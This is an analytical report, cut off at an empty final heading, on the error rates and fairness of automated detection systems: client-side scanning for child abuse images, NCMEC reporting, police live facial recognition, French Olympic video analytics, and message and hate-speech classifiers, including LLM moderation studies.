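*Encryption in the EU Chat Control talks* (2026) reports that a group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. The software checks everyone's content, whether or not they are under suspicion. It can match any picture, so whoever controls the list decides what the phone looks for, and the phone's owner cannot inspect the list. Ofcom adds that an attacker may be able to take apart the software on a phone and extract the hash function or part of the database, and that this is harder for a company to counter on a phone than on its own server.

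The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British child-protection charity, replied in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, already in use and privacy-preserving. This is a reasonable defence of the matching itself, which can pick out a listed image without anyone reading the rest of a user's messages. It leaves open who controls the list, and whether governments would later want the same software to look for new images and grooming, which requires interpreting private content. But if a service doesn't scan, known abuse images can pass through it undetected unless a user reports them. As of late November 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of their planned rules.

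### From a flagged image to the police

Suppose that somebody uploads an abuse image to an unencrypted service run by a US company.

1. The company's software finds a match in its hash list, or a classifier gives the image a high score. No person has looked yet.
2. An employee may open the image, or the company may report it on the strength of the alert alone. In the United States, this choice can affect whether police need a warrant to open the file.
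3. The company sends NCMEC a CyberTip, a report of suspected child sexual exploitation. US law requires this once a company becomes aware of suspected abuse material.
4. NCMEC's software compares the file with those its analysts have already labelled. If it recognises the image, an analyst may not look at it again. If the image is new, an analyst may view it and record details such as the child's estimated age.
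5. NCMEC classes the report as a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to act on. It classes the report as "informational" if it contains too little, or if the image is viral and companies have reported it many times. An analyst may examine the report further, especially if a child seems to be in immediate danger.
6. A police force receives the report through software that helps it sort and rank its queue. An officer may open the image, or the report may wait behind more urgent ones.

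A known image could therefore reach the police without anyone opening that copy. If its hash came from NCMEC's list, analysts had already reviewed the image at least three times, a more careful check than most moderation decisions get. But their review established only what the image shows. Someone still has to find out who uploaded it and whether another person had taken over the account.

The case for automating the early steps is strong. Pictures of one abused child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that providers sent in 2025 were unique. Without matching, analysts would view many of the same pictures repeatedly, leaving them less time for new ones, which may show a child still in danger. Dalins and colleagues conservatively estimate that such repeat exposures happen hundreds of thousands of times a year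 in Australian law enforcement.

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, but that total is a poor measure of how many offenders or children were involved. More than a million reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found possible abuse material in AI training data and supplied no actionable information about offenders or victims. More than 10% of all industry reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. NCMEC can make those reports available to federal police but cannot refer them to a local force. It escalated more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

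An inspector can ask a provider what share of its reports an employee checked before sending, with separate figures for hash matches and classifier alerts. A low share for hash matches may be defensible if the hash list is good. For classifier alerts, a low share could mean that the first person to judge a family photograph is an NCMEC analyst or a police officer.

### School accounts and prison calls

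Schools use similar software to search pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm, threats or abuse, and pupils have little choice about being scanned. Lightspeed Systems, which sells such software to schools, also files CyberTips with NCMEC, which lists it among the companies whose 2025 reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence.

Some prisons use software to transcribe recorded phone calls and search the transcripts for suspicious words or topics. The software can transcribe a caller's words incorrectly, a problem that written messages do not have. A reviewer who reads only the transcript will probably not notice these errors, so the check should include listening to the call.

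## Measuring how often camera alerts are wrong, and for whom

There are two main ways to measure a camera system's errors. In a laboratory test, researchers run the software on photographs of people whose identities they know, so they can count every correct match, miss and false match. In a field count, police record what happened after each alert on the street. A field count reflects real crowds and weather, but it leaves out misses.

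Police can fill that gap with a staged test, in which they add volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, send the volunteers past the camera at known times, and count the alerts that follow. Few forces publish such results, so most public accuracy claims come from laboratory tests or counts of alerts.

### Laboratory tests

NIST, the US standards agency, runs many vendors' algorithms on the same sets of photographs. This makes it easier to compare products fairly, since no vendor can choose easy pictures. But the results are a poor guide to errors on a particular street, because most of NIST's low error rates come from mugshots, and street cameras rarely get pictures that good.

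The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers Cognitec software that British police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database. The test used about 180,000 custody photographs and pictures of 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

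At a threshold of 0.9, the software found 92% of the people who were in the database and returned no matches for people who weren't. At 0.7, it found 99.8%, but about a third of the searches for people who weren't in the database returned a match. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99.8% identification or zero false matches, but no single setting achieved both.

Such results may not apply to police work, partly because of image quality. The volunteers' faces were in focus, with their eyes open, but police searches typically start from CCTV, doorbell, dashcam or phone footage. Aaj News' *Police expand live facial recognition use across London streets* reports that the Metropolitan Police (the Met) builds its live watchlist mainly from custody photographs because CCTV images are not accurate enough.

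Database size is another. The police database holds about 19 million images, more than 100 times as many as the test database. At a threshold of 0.85, only 0.2% of the test searches for absent people returned a stranger. If every comparison carried the same independent risk, the equivalent figure for the full database would be about 19%:

1 − (1 − 0.002)^(19,000,000 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 0.19

The true figure is probably lower, because false matches tend to cluster on faces that resemble many others.

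Match thresholds don't carry over between products because each vendor has its own scoring scale. Essex Police said it would set its live facial recognition system at "0.6 or above" to treat demographic groups equally. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, campaigners at Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from a test of NEC's software, while Essex used Corsight's. Essex now publishes a National Physical Laboratory evaluation of the Corsight product. The force also paused its deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, the data protection regulator.

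Even a test of the right vendor's software may cover a different version from the one in use. The police database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software although 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec said its upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias, but searches on the old version did not benefit from them.

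### Counts from the street

Western Australia's police ran a live facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026. According to the force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, the cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces over 100 deployments and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. The force gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is the nine incorrect alerts divided by the number of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.1%, so about 97% of alerts were correct.

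Those two error rates differ by a factor of more than 4,700 because the first is a share of everyone who walked past, and the software matched almost none of them to anybody. The rate per face is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van, but the rate per alert is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

London's figures are larger. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in 2025. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces and says 0.56% of alerts were false, which implies about 2,100 alerts in total if 12 of them were false.

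| | London, 2025 | Western Australia, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces scanned | about 3.5 million | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | about 2,100 | 292 |
| False alerts | 12 | 9 |
| False alerts per face | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 153,000 |
| False share of alerts | 0.56% | 3.1% |
| Precision | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct alerts per face | about 1 in 1,600 | about 1 in 4,900 |

An alert in Western Australia was more than five times as likely to be false as one in London, partly because the Australian system wrongly flagged passers-by about twice as often. The rest of the difference comes from the crowds and the watchlists, which made a passer-by in London about three times as likely to trigger a correct alert. London's watchlist has about 17,000 people, and Western Australia's has 8,000, according to AAP's *AI-assisted face scanning tech nabbing wanted people*.

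Within a single trial, precision also depends on the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, the Australian cameras scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. At the trial's average false positive rate, one or two of those alerts would be false, so precision would be nearer 90% than 97%.

The precision of camera alerts in London has changed greatly, so an old failure rate can be as misleading as a vendor's best result. South East Londoner reports that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020, when the Met used the technology only three times.

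These calculations depend on how police classify each alert. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists true alerts that officers confirmed separately from those they did not. The first four deployments of the year, on 6 and 8 January, produced 33 alerts from about 61,000 faces. The Met counted all 33 as true, although one was unconfirmed. That one alert is 3% of the total, several times the false share that London reports for 2025, so how unconfirmed alerts are counted could noticeably change the result. An inspector should calculate precision twice, counting unconfirmed alerts first as true and then as false.

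A correct match also doesn't always lead to an arrest. Those 33 alerts led to 15 arrests, four other outcomes and 14 cases of no action. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) reports 1,130 arrests in 2025 and 925 people whom police stopped without taking further action. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, wants the Met to stop using the technology. Most of the 925 cannot have been false alerts, because the Met recorded only 12. The watchlist includes people under court orders, and an officer may stop one of them and find that they are complying. In Western Australia, police arrested 122 people and also identified and spoke to 146 registered sex offenders. Precision doesn't show whether such checks justify the scanning, which is a policy question.

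### Claims of perfect accuracy

Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after 61 alerts, all correct, from 180,000 faces, as Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports. That is a claim about precision, and it leaves out anyone on the watchlist who walked past undetected. It also comes from a small sample. When no errors occur in n independent trials, a rough 95% upper limit for the true error rate is

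3 ÷ n

For 61 alerts, this gives about 5%. The Sussex result is therefore compatible with a system that gets one alert in 20 wrong.

A trial at the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025 provides even weaker evidence. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports no false alerts among about 7,500 faces. By the same rule, the true rate could be as high as one false alert per 2,500 faces, more than 100 times London's rate. If the trial's target of a 0.1% false alert rate was per face, a system that just met it would have produced about 3,500 false alerts in London in 2025, more than all the correct alerts there.

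A very low false positive rate doesn't show that a system finds anyone. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a £320,000 trial at London stations, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology (Liang, 2026, *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The Met's six-month pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon had almost the same false positive rate, with one false alert from 470,000 faces (Biometric Update, *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*), but it led to 173 arrests (SC Media, 2026, *London police to expand live facial recognition use*).

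### Behaviour and weapon alerts in France

Event-detection software makes far more mistakes than the live face systems in London and Perth. The official evaluation of France's Olympic experiment, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées au moyen de systèmes* (2025), gives counts from the Paris police, RATP and SNCF. Each operator had its own cameras, settings and criteria, so small differences between their counts mean little.

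| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry to a forbidden zone | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 79% |
| Entry to a forbidden zone | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 74% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 88% |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 90% |
| Wrong direction of travel | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 100% |
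| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Start of a fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 57% |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 22% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 33% |

The software did best when the rule was mostly about position or number, such as whether someone had crossed a line or how many people were in an area. It did worst when the rule depended on a relationship, such as that between a bag and its owner. The two perfect scores are weak evidence because one is based on 21 alerts and the other on two. Outdoors at one venue, moving branches, animals and insects also set off forbidden-zone alerts.

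The table has no row for detecting people on the ground after a fall because the Paris police abandoned that function before the operational phase. During setup, the software confused people with any object of similar size. The committee judged both fall and fire detection very unsatisfactory.

The alerts helped less than their technical precision suggests. RATP considered 14 of its 2,085 alerts operationally relevant, less than 1%. The share was higher for the Paris police during the Paralympics, when 55 of 431 alerts led the command room to act. A heavy police presence can make automated alerts less useful, since officers may already be dealing with the problem.

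A trial in Cannes provided a rare independent assessment of weapon detection. The improved version of the software detected soldiers' guns but also flagged toy pistols, bag straps and pushchairs. Wintics, which supplied the other operators, didn't offer weapon detection because it considered its own software not good enough. The Cannes trial didn't establish a hit rate, which would require counting every gun that passed the cameras, including those the software missed. Buyers should ask for tests with guns that are held, partly hidden and carried in a crowd, as well as tests with umbrellas, phones and toys.

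The evaluation also shows how misses can escape notice. The operators rarely had people watch the same video to find events that the software had missed. When SNCF looked into overcrowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, it found that none of its crowd-density cameras could have captured the problem, so the software missed it without misreading any image. The committee wanted staff to act out abandoned bags, intrusions and fires under real conditions, which would have tested the camera positions as well as the software.

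The software worked better in corridors than in open spaces and worse at night, and it gave fewer false alerts when cameras were closer. Some cameras sent video over mobile connections too slow for reliable detection. Even if an algorithm can recognise an event in the laboratory, it needs to be tested at each site.

### Unequal errors in the police database search

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph was wrong far more often for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms, which match faces rather than guess sex, and found that many produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The size of the gap varied greatly between algorithms.

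The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test found such a gap in software that British police were still using. The table shows how often searches for people not in the database still returned at least one face above the threshold.

| Person in the search image | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
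| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| All volunteers | 0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |

At 0.8, the rate for Black women was about 100 times the rate for white women. That ratio is unreliable, because the 0.1% for white women must come from about one search. But the gap is clearly real. At 0.75, where both groups had more errors, the rate for Black women was still 12 times as high. At 0.7, the ratio falls to about five, but the gap in percentage points is far wider than at 0.8. It is therefore better to publish the rates than a single ratio.

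Age mattered too. At 0.8, the false match rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41.

A strict threshold of 0.9 removed the false matches but not all the inequality. Of the volunteers in the database, the software found 98% of those who were Asian, 91% of those who were white and 87% of those who were Black. A missed match may let a suspect go unnoticed or leave a missing person unidentified.

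In this kind of search, a false match mainly affects the person whose custody photograph the software wrongly returns, because that person may become a suspect. Most of the wrong candidates in the test belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the search image, so a high false match rate for images of Black women puts Black women whose photographs are in the database at greater risk.

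Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced it, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The chiefs reversed the decision the following month after forces complained of lost leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

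That fall is hard to interpret because it includes all possible matches, right and wrong, so it is not enough to justify the lower setting. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 removed every false match and lost only about 8% of the true ones. Police often use poor images, which may produce lower scores, so the real loss of true matches could have been much larger. To find out, police could rerun a sample of old searches at both thresholds and check how many candidates turned out to be the right person.

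The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a clue, saying that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower achieved this, and large gaps between groups appeared at those thresholds.

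The Home Office described the problem as limited to certain circumstances and said that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, called the problem "a concerning in-built bias". Police make about 25,000 of these searches a month. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from them, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned because of a false match. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that, it says, can run at settings with no significant demographic variation. An inspector would need to check that police use those settings.

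### The ethnicity of London's false alerts

London's live system uses different software, NEC's NeoFace, which the National Physical Laboratory tested in 2023. Computer Weekly reports that Black volunteers had significantly more false positives than Asian or white volunteers at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56. ID Tech Wire reports one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, the setting in the Met's January 2026 records. It concluded that 0.64 eliminates the possibility of demographic bias.

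That conclusion goes too far, because a test that produces no false positives leaves no errors to compare between groups. A system that scans millions of faces may still produce false positives, and they may be more common in some groups than in others.

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in London between September 2024 and September 2025. Officers did not stop four of the 10 people, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The BBC reported that eight of the 10 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that no demographic imbalance was statistically significant.

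Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a gap, but whether they suggest one depends on the racial makeup of the crowd that passed the cameras. Suppose the software is equally likely to flag any innocent passer-by. If half of those passers-by were Black, there would be about a 5% chance that eight or more of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. If 30% were Black, the chance would be about 0.2%. On this comparison, the Met's claim holds only if at least close to half of the crowd was Black.

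The Met has no record of the crowd's make-up because it deletes the biometric data of people who trigger no alert. Observers could estimate the make-up by recording the apparent ethnicity of a sample of passers-by at each deployment. Adding up several years of false alerts would also help, if the software and threshold stayed the same.

### How equal error rates can produce unequal harm

Camera placement can create unequal harm even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose the software wrongly flags one passer-by in 100,000, whatever their ethnicity. If cameras scan one group three times as often as another of the same size, members of that group will be wrongly flagged three times as often.

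Garbett found that the Met used its cameras disproportionately in areas with more Black, Asian or mixed-ethnicity residents than the London average. South East Londoner reports that the Met attributes the uneven alerts to its choice of crime hotspots. The Met's policy defines a hotspot as an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local policing area.

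A good argument for that policy is that a camera will usually find more wanted people in a high-crime area, which raises precision, and the residents may benefit most from the arrests. But innocent residents are also scanned and mistakenly stopped more often. Because the Met chooses the locations, a test of the software cannot show whether that burden is fair.

The watchlist can have a similar effect. False matches usually involve two people from the same demographic group, so people whose group has more faces on the watchlist have more potential lookalikes on it. Suppose a watchlist has 12,000 people from group A and 4,000 from group B. The software falsely matches one in 100 million comparisons between members of the same group, and never confuses members of different groups.

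| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faces on the watchlist | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| False alerts per million people scanned | 120 | 40 |
| False alerts if cameras scan two million from A and one million from B | 240 | 40 |

The software is equally accurate in each comparison, but group A receives six times as many false alerts. The Met's watchlist comes mainly from custody photographs, so past arrests can affect who is at risk of a false match.

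The National Physical Laboratory found a related effect in database searches. It calculated who would appear as the top false candidate if the demographic mix of the search images matched police arrest figures instead of being even across groups. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women's share of false candidates fell from 37% to 9%, because police arrest relatively few Black women. That was still well above their share of the arrests used in the calculation, which was about 1%. White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false candidates. The laboratory concluded that the choice of search images can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

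To assess the overall burden, an inspector needs the number of scans, alerts, false alerts and stops for each group and location, and the make-up of the watchlist. Some of this information may not exist. When Garbett asked whether Londoners could get a record of being stopped after an alert, the Mayor replied that police have no duty to record such a stop.

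## Measuring how often flagged messages and posts are innocent, and for whom

Suppose a service carries 1 billion messages a day, of which 1,000 are illegal. Its detector flags 90% of the illegal messages and 0.1% of the innocent ones. Each day it flags 900 illegal messages and about 1 million innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewers would need about 8,300 hours to check a day's flags, or roughly 1,040 eight-hour shifts.

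Most flags would still be false with a much better detector. London's live facial recognition wrongly flagged about one face in 290,000 in 2025. A message detector with that false positive rate would raise about 3,400 false flags a day alongside the 900 true ones.

The invented base rate of one in a million is close to a real figure. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM, or 2.7 per million, according to the European Commission's 2025 assessment of voluntary scanning in the EU, *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232*.

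### Error rates of each method

Hash matching can produce far fewer false positives than the detector in the example. The European Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, citing co-creator Hany Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress. At that rate, a service that scanned a billion pictures a day would average one false match every 50 days. The estimate comes from tests, and it doesn't cover innocent pictures wrongly added to the list.

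Classifiers for new images make more mistakes, and their advertised figures need careful reading. Thorn, a nonprofit that makes detection software, has said its classifier can reach 99% precision, which the Commission's assessment treats as equivalent to a 0.1% false positive rate. If the classifier catches 90% of CSAM, those two figures are consistent only when about one in ten scanned images is CSAM. That might be true of a test set or a suspect's hard drive, but on the service in the example, the same false positive rate gives a precision of 0.09%.

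The assessment cites research in which machine-learning methods reached 92% accuracy in detecting grooming, meaning that they classified 92% of all cases correctly. Accuracy is not very informative when true cases are rare, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate on the example service.

Yubo, a social app for young people, has reported better results from live use than the example would suggest. Its moderators took no action on 20% of automatic grooming flags in 2023 and 13% in 2024. To match the 2024 figure at the example's base rate, a detector could wrongly flag only about one in 7 million innocent messages. Yubo probably has an easier task, because grooming is presumably more common on an app where teenagers meet strangers. It may also use a high threshold for flagging, and its figures don't include the grooming it misses.

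### A million false reports from Amazon

Hash matching loses its advantage when the cut-off for a match is loose. In 2025 Amazon reported 1,098,047 possible matches to NCMEC after comparing billions of items, gathered from the public web to train AI, with known abuse images. Amazon says that people later reviewed the matches and confirmed only 4,376, so 99.6% were false. The company withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports, about 5% of everything NCMEC received that year.

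An Amazon spokesperson said in January 2026 that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon scanned billions of items, so its false positive rate was probably below 0.1%, lower than in the worked example, but almost all the flags were still wrong.

The loose setting was reasonable for cleaning training data, where a false match removes one picture out of billions, but it was a poor basis for reports to a child-protection centre. A company can set a low threshold for discarding an image and still require a person to confirm the match before reporting it. Amazon Photos, the company's consumer storage service, already had people verify hash matches, and reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Amazon has since added human review for its web data,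 according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

The false reports wasted NCMEC's time, but they contained no information about suspects, so they probably put nobody under suspicion. The same setting on private accounts could have led to false accusations against very many people.

### Error data from European providers

Five companies sent the Commission figures for 2023 and 2024, but they counted errors in such different ways that nobody can rank them. The companies were scanning under an exemption from EU privacy rules. The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reports that the exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026, but that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would continue scanning.

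| Provider | What it counted as an error | Rate in 2024 | Innocent users it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Those whose pictures the reviewer also misjudged |
| Meta | Items restored and account actions reversed after an appeal | 0.12% (about 1,800 of 1.5 million) | Those who did not appeal, or lost |
| LinkedIn | Account actions reversed, as a share of appeals | 0% (0 of 0) | Those who did not appeal, or lost |
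| Microsoft | Too little data to calculate a rate | None | All |
| Yubo | Grooming flags on which moderators took no action | 13% | Those whom the moderator also misjudged |

Meta's rate looks better than Google's but is weaker evidence. Users appealed only about 5% of Meta's decisions, and about 2% of those appeals succeeded. People who sent abuse material have little reason to appeal, which would partly explain the low appeal rate. Innocent people may also decide not to appeal, out of fear or embarrassment.

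Google's figures show that an error rate for pictures cannot be used as an error rate for people. Its reviewers rejected 10 flagged items in 2024, but Google reinstated 19 of the 216 accounts whose owners appealed, possibly because a picture can be illegal even if the account's owner did not send it. The companies did not explain the reinstatements, and the European Commission says it cannot draw conclusions from them.

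Each company also combined its technologies into one figure, so a very accurate hash matcher could hide a poor classifier. An inspector should ask for separate rates for known images, new images and grooming, and for a second reviewer's opinion on a sample of the first reviewer's decisions. No company reported how much it missed. A fall in reports can't show this either, since it may only mean that companies can see less. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of a worldwide fall to encryption.

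### What reaches the police

In 2024, Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 tips from NCMEC. Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and the other 48% were not, according to *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), a joint release by the BKA, the interior ministry and the federal abuse commissioner. The share was similar in 2023, when a Bundestag document counts 89,336 relevant tips, about half of the 180,287 received.

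US companies report under US law and their own rules, and some of what they report may be legal in Germany, so 48% is not necessarily the software's error rate. But the result is similar for the people affected, because police have examined their private pictures or messages even though they broke no German law.

More tips also don't necessarily produce more investigations. In Denmark, reports rose from 7,556 in 2022 to 10,918 in 2024, while new cases fell from 2,474 to 2,097. Swedish police ran a national operation in 2023 to clear low-priority NCMEC reports, some dating from 2018.

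Meta is by far the largest source of tips. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million CyberTips in the last quarter of 2025. More than 2 million were about abuse images and videos that had been shared or re-shared, and more than 660,000 were about inappropriate interactions with children, such as asking a child for sexual pictures.

NCMEC complained to the US Senate about the quality of such reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises its complaints about eight companies, which together supplied 81% of reports in 2025. They describe several different problems:

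- **Irrelevant material.** TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, and Discord reported adult pornography and gore. Meta had an "adult classifier" to detect users who might be lying about their age, and its mistakes led to false reports.
- **Missing information.** More than 90% of X.AI's reports were at first unusable because they said too little about the user. Only 4% of Grindr's gave any location.
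- **Weak reports of contact with children.** NCMEC found quality problems in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports of enticement and trafficking, many of which police could not pursue.

Police gave feedback on some Snapchat reports and rated more than 80% of those as unusable. They may be more likely to give feedback on bad reports, so the figure may not hold for all of Snapchat's reports. The Washington Times (2026) describes investigators flooded with "innocuous" images of children or adults.

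Meta replied that the facts were more nuanced than NCMEC's letter suggested, and that its high volume reflects its investment in detection. By August 2026, NCMEC said all eight companies had significantly improved their reports. Police could help further by recording why they close each tip, with separate codes for innocent content, legal content, duplicates and reports without enough information. Only innocent content is clearly a detection error, and each of the other categories needs a different remedy.

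### Children and offenders found

EU member states reported 22,473 identified child victims for 2024. Germany accounts for 19,344 of them, and its count includes cases unrelated to scanning or even the internet. Austria counts only children identified from NCMEC reports. It found 13 from about 16,000 reports in 2023 and six from about 18,000 in 2024. Sweden counts only convictions connected with NCMEC reports. It had 123 in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024, though the last figure may be low because it includes only final judgments.

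These numbers understate the benefit. A report from one country may lead to an offender or child in another, and removing a known image spares the victim its further circulation, even if police rescued the child years ago. Romania identified no Romanian victims and explained that most of the material was already known internationally.

Scanning also produces leads that police value. According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, the BKA's president said that 75% of leads currently identify a suspect, but that the volume of reports was overwhelming his officers. According to the Bundestag document, a considerable share of solved cases already depends on NCMEC's tips. In 2025, NCMEC received more than 800 reports in which an offender had travelled to meet a child.

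Both sides of the European argument over scanning use the same incomplete record. The European Commission found "no indications" that the scanning was disproportionate, but admitted that the data were insufficient for a definite answer. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against scanning, replies that the Commission failed to connect the scanning to convictions. He is right, but that failure doesn't show that scanning has no benefit. A member state could settle much of this by following a random sample of tips from the original flag to the end of any investigation.

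ECLAG (2025), a coalition of child-safety groups, compares detection technology to a metal detector, which reacts to metal and ignores everything else underground. The comparison suits strict hash matching but not a grooming classifier, which has to interpret a conversation. Metal detectors also often react to unwanted objects, such as bottle caps.

### Parents and pupils under suspicion

In August 2022, *The New York Times* described two American fathers whom Google had reported over medical photographs of their sons. One, in San Francisco, had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse wanted pictures before a video consultation. His phone saved copies to his Google account, and software flagged them. Google disabled the account, and he lost his email, photographs and phone number. Police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore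 the account. The other father, in Houston, had taken pictures because his son's doctor asked for them.

At the time, Google had people review flagged images before reporting them. If a reviewer confirmed these pictures, Google would class them as correct flags under the method it uses to count errors for the Commission. The reviewer had the pictures but not the nurse's request, so looking more carefully might have led to the same decision. A parent could have supplied the missing context if Google had asked before closing the account, although warning a real offender might let him destroy evidence. Restoring an account after police have cleared its owner is much less risky.

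The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle, a school monitoring program, raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that monitoring software had flagged, and she spent the night in jail.

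A precision of about one in three may be acceptable if an alert leads to a quiet talk with a counsellor, but it is far too low to justify an arrest. The case for accepting it is stronger where a missed case could be a suicide. Schools therefore need to decide who receives each kind of alert before they choose a threshold.

### Tests of LLMs on public posts

Prohibited posts are usually more common on social media than abuse images are in private messages, so the base rate is less of a problem. But deciding whether a post breaks a rule is harder, and researchers generally score software against people's labels for the same posts.

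A German study from January 2025, by Manuel Weber and colleagues, compared GPT-4o with two specialised moderation tools on 1,592 reader comments from online newspapers. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones more closely than either tool's, and it scored about five percentage points above the dataset's existing benchmark. Part of the score gave more weight to finding hate speech than to avoiding false alarms, so a newspaper worried about deleting lawful comments would also need the false positive rate. GPT-4o is several generations old, and current models may do better.

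Detection systems can look more accurate than they are when test sets contain more hate speech than real feeds do. *HateDay* (2025), by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, avoided this by taking random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022. The samples covered eight languages and four English-speaking countries, and people labelled each tweet. Publicly available detection models did much worse on these samples than on the usual academic datasets, particularly in non-European languages. Hate speech was so rare in the samples that even a modest false positive rate produced too many false flags for the models to be used without human supervision.

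Different models can also score the same post differently. In 2025, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million constructed English sentences about 125 groups of people through seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Perspective API. The systems' scores for the same sentence often differed widely, and the size of the difference depended on the group mentioned. The comparison can't show which system is right, but it does mean that a platform that changes supplier may change which groups it protects without changing its policy.

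Platforms' own figures can be harder to interpret than these studies. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Like the Western Australian police's error rate per face, this is a share of everything the system processed. If users produced 200 billion items, Meta could have wrongly removed nearly 200 million, though the real number may be far lower. The share of *removed* items that broke no rule would be more informative. Meta also says a bug more than doubled its false positives during a very brief part of the last quarter of 2025, an increase that a quarterly average would largely hide.

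### Dialect, language and politics

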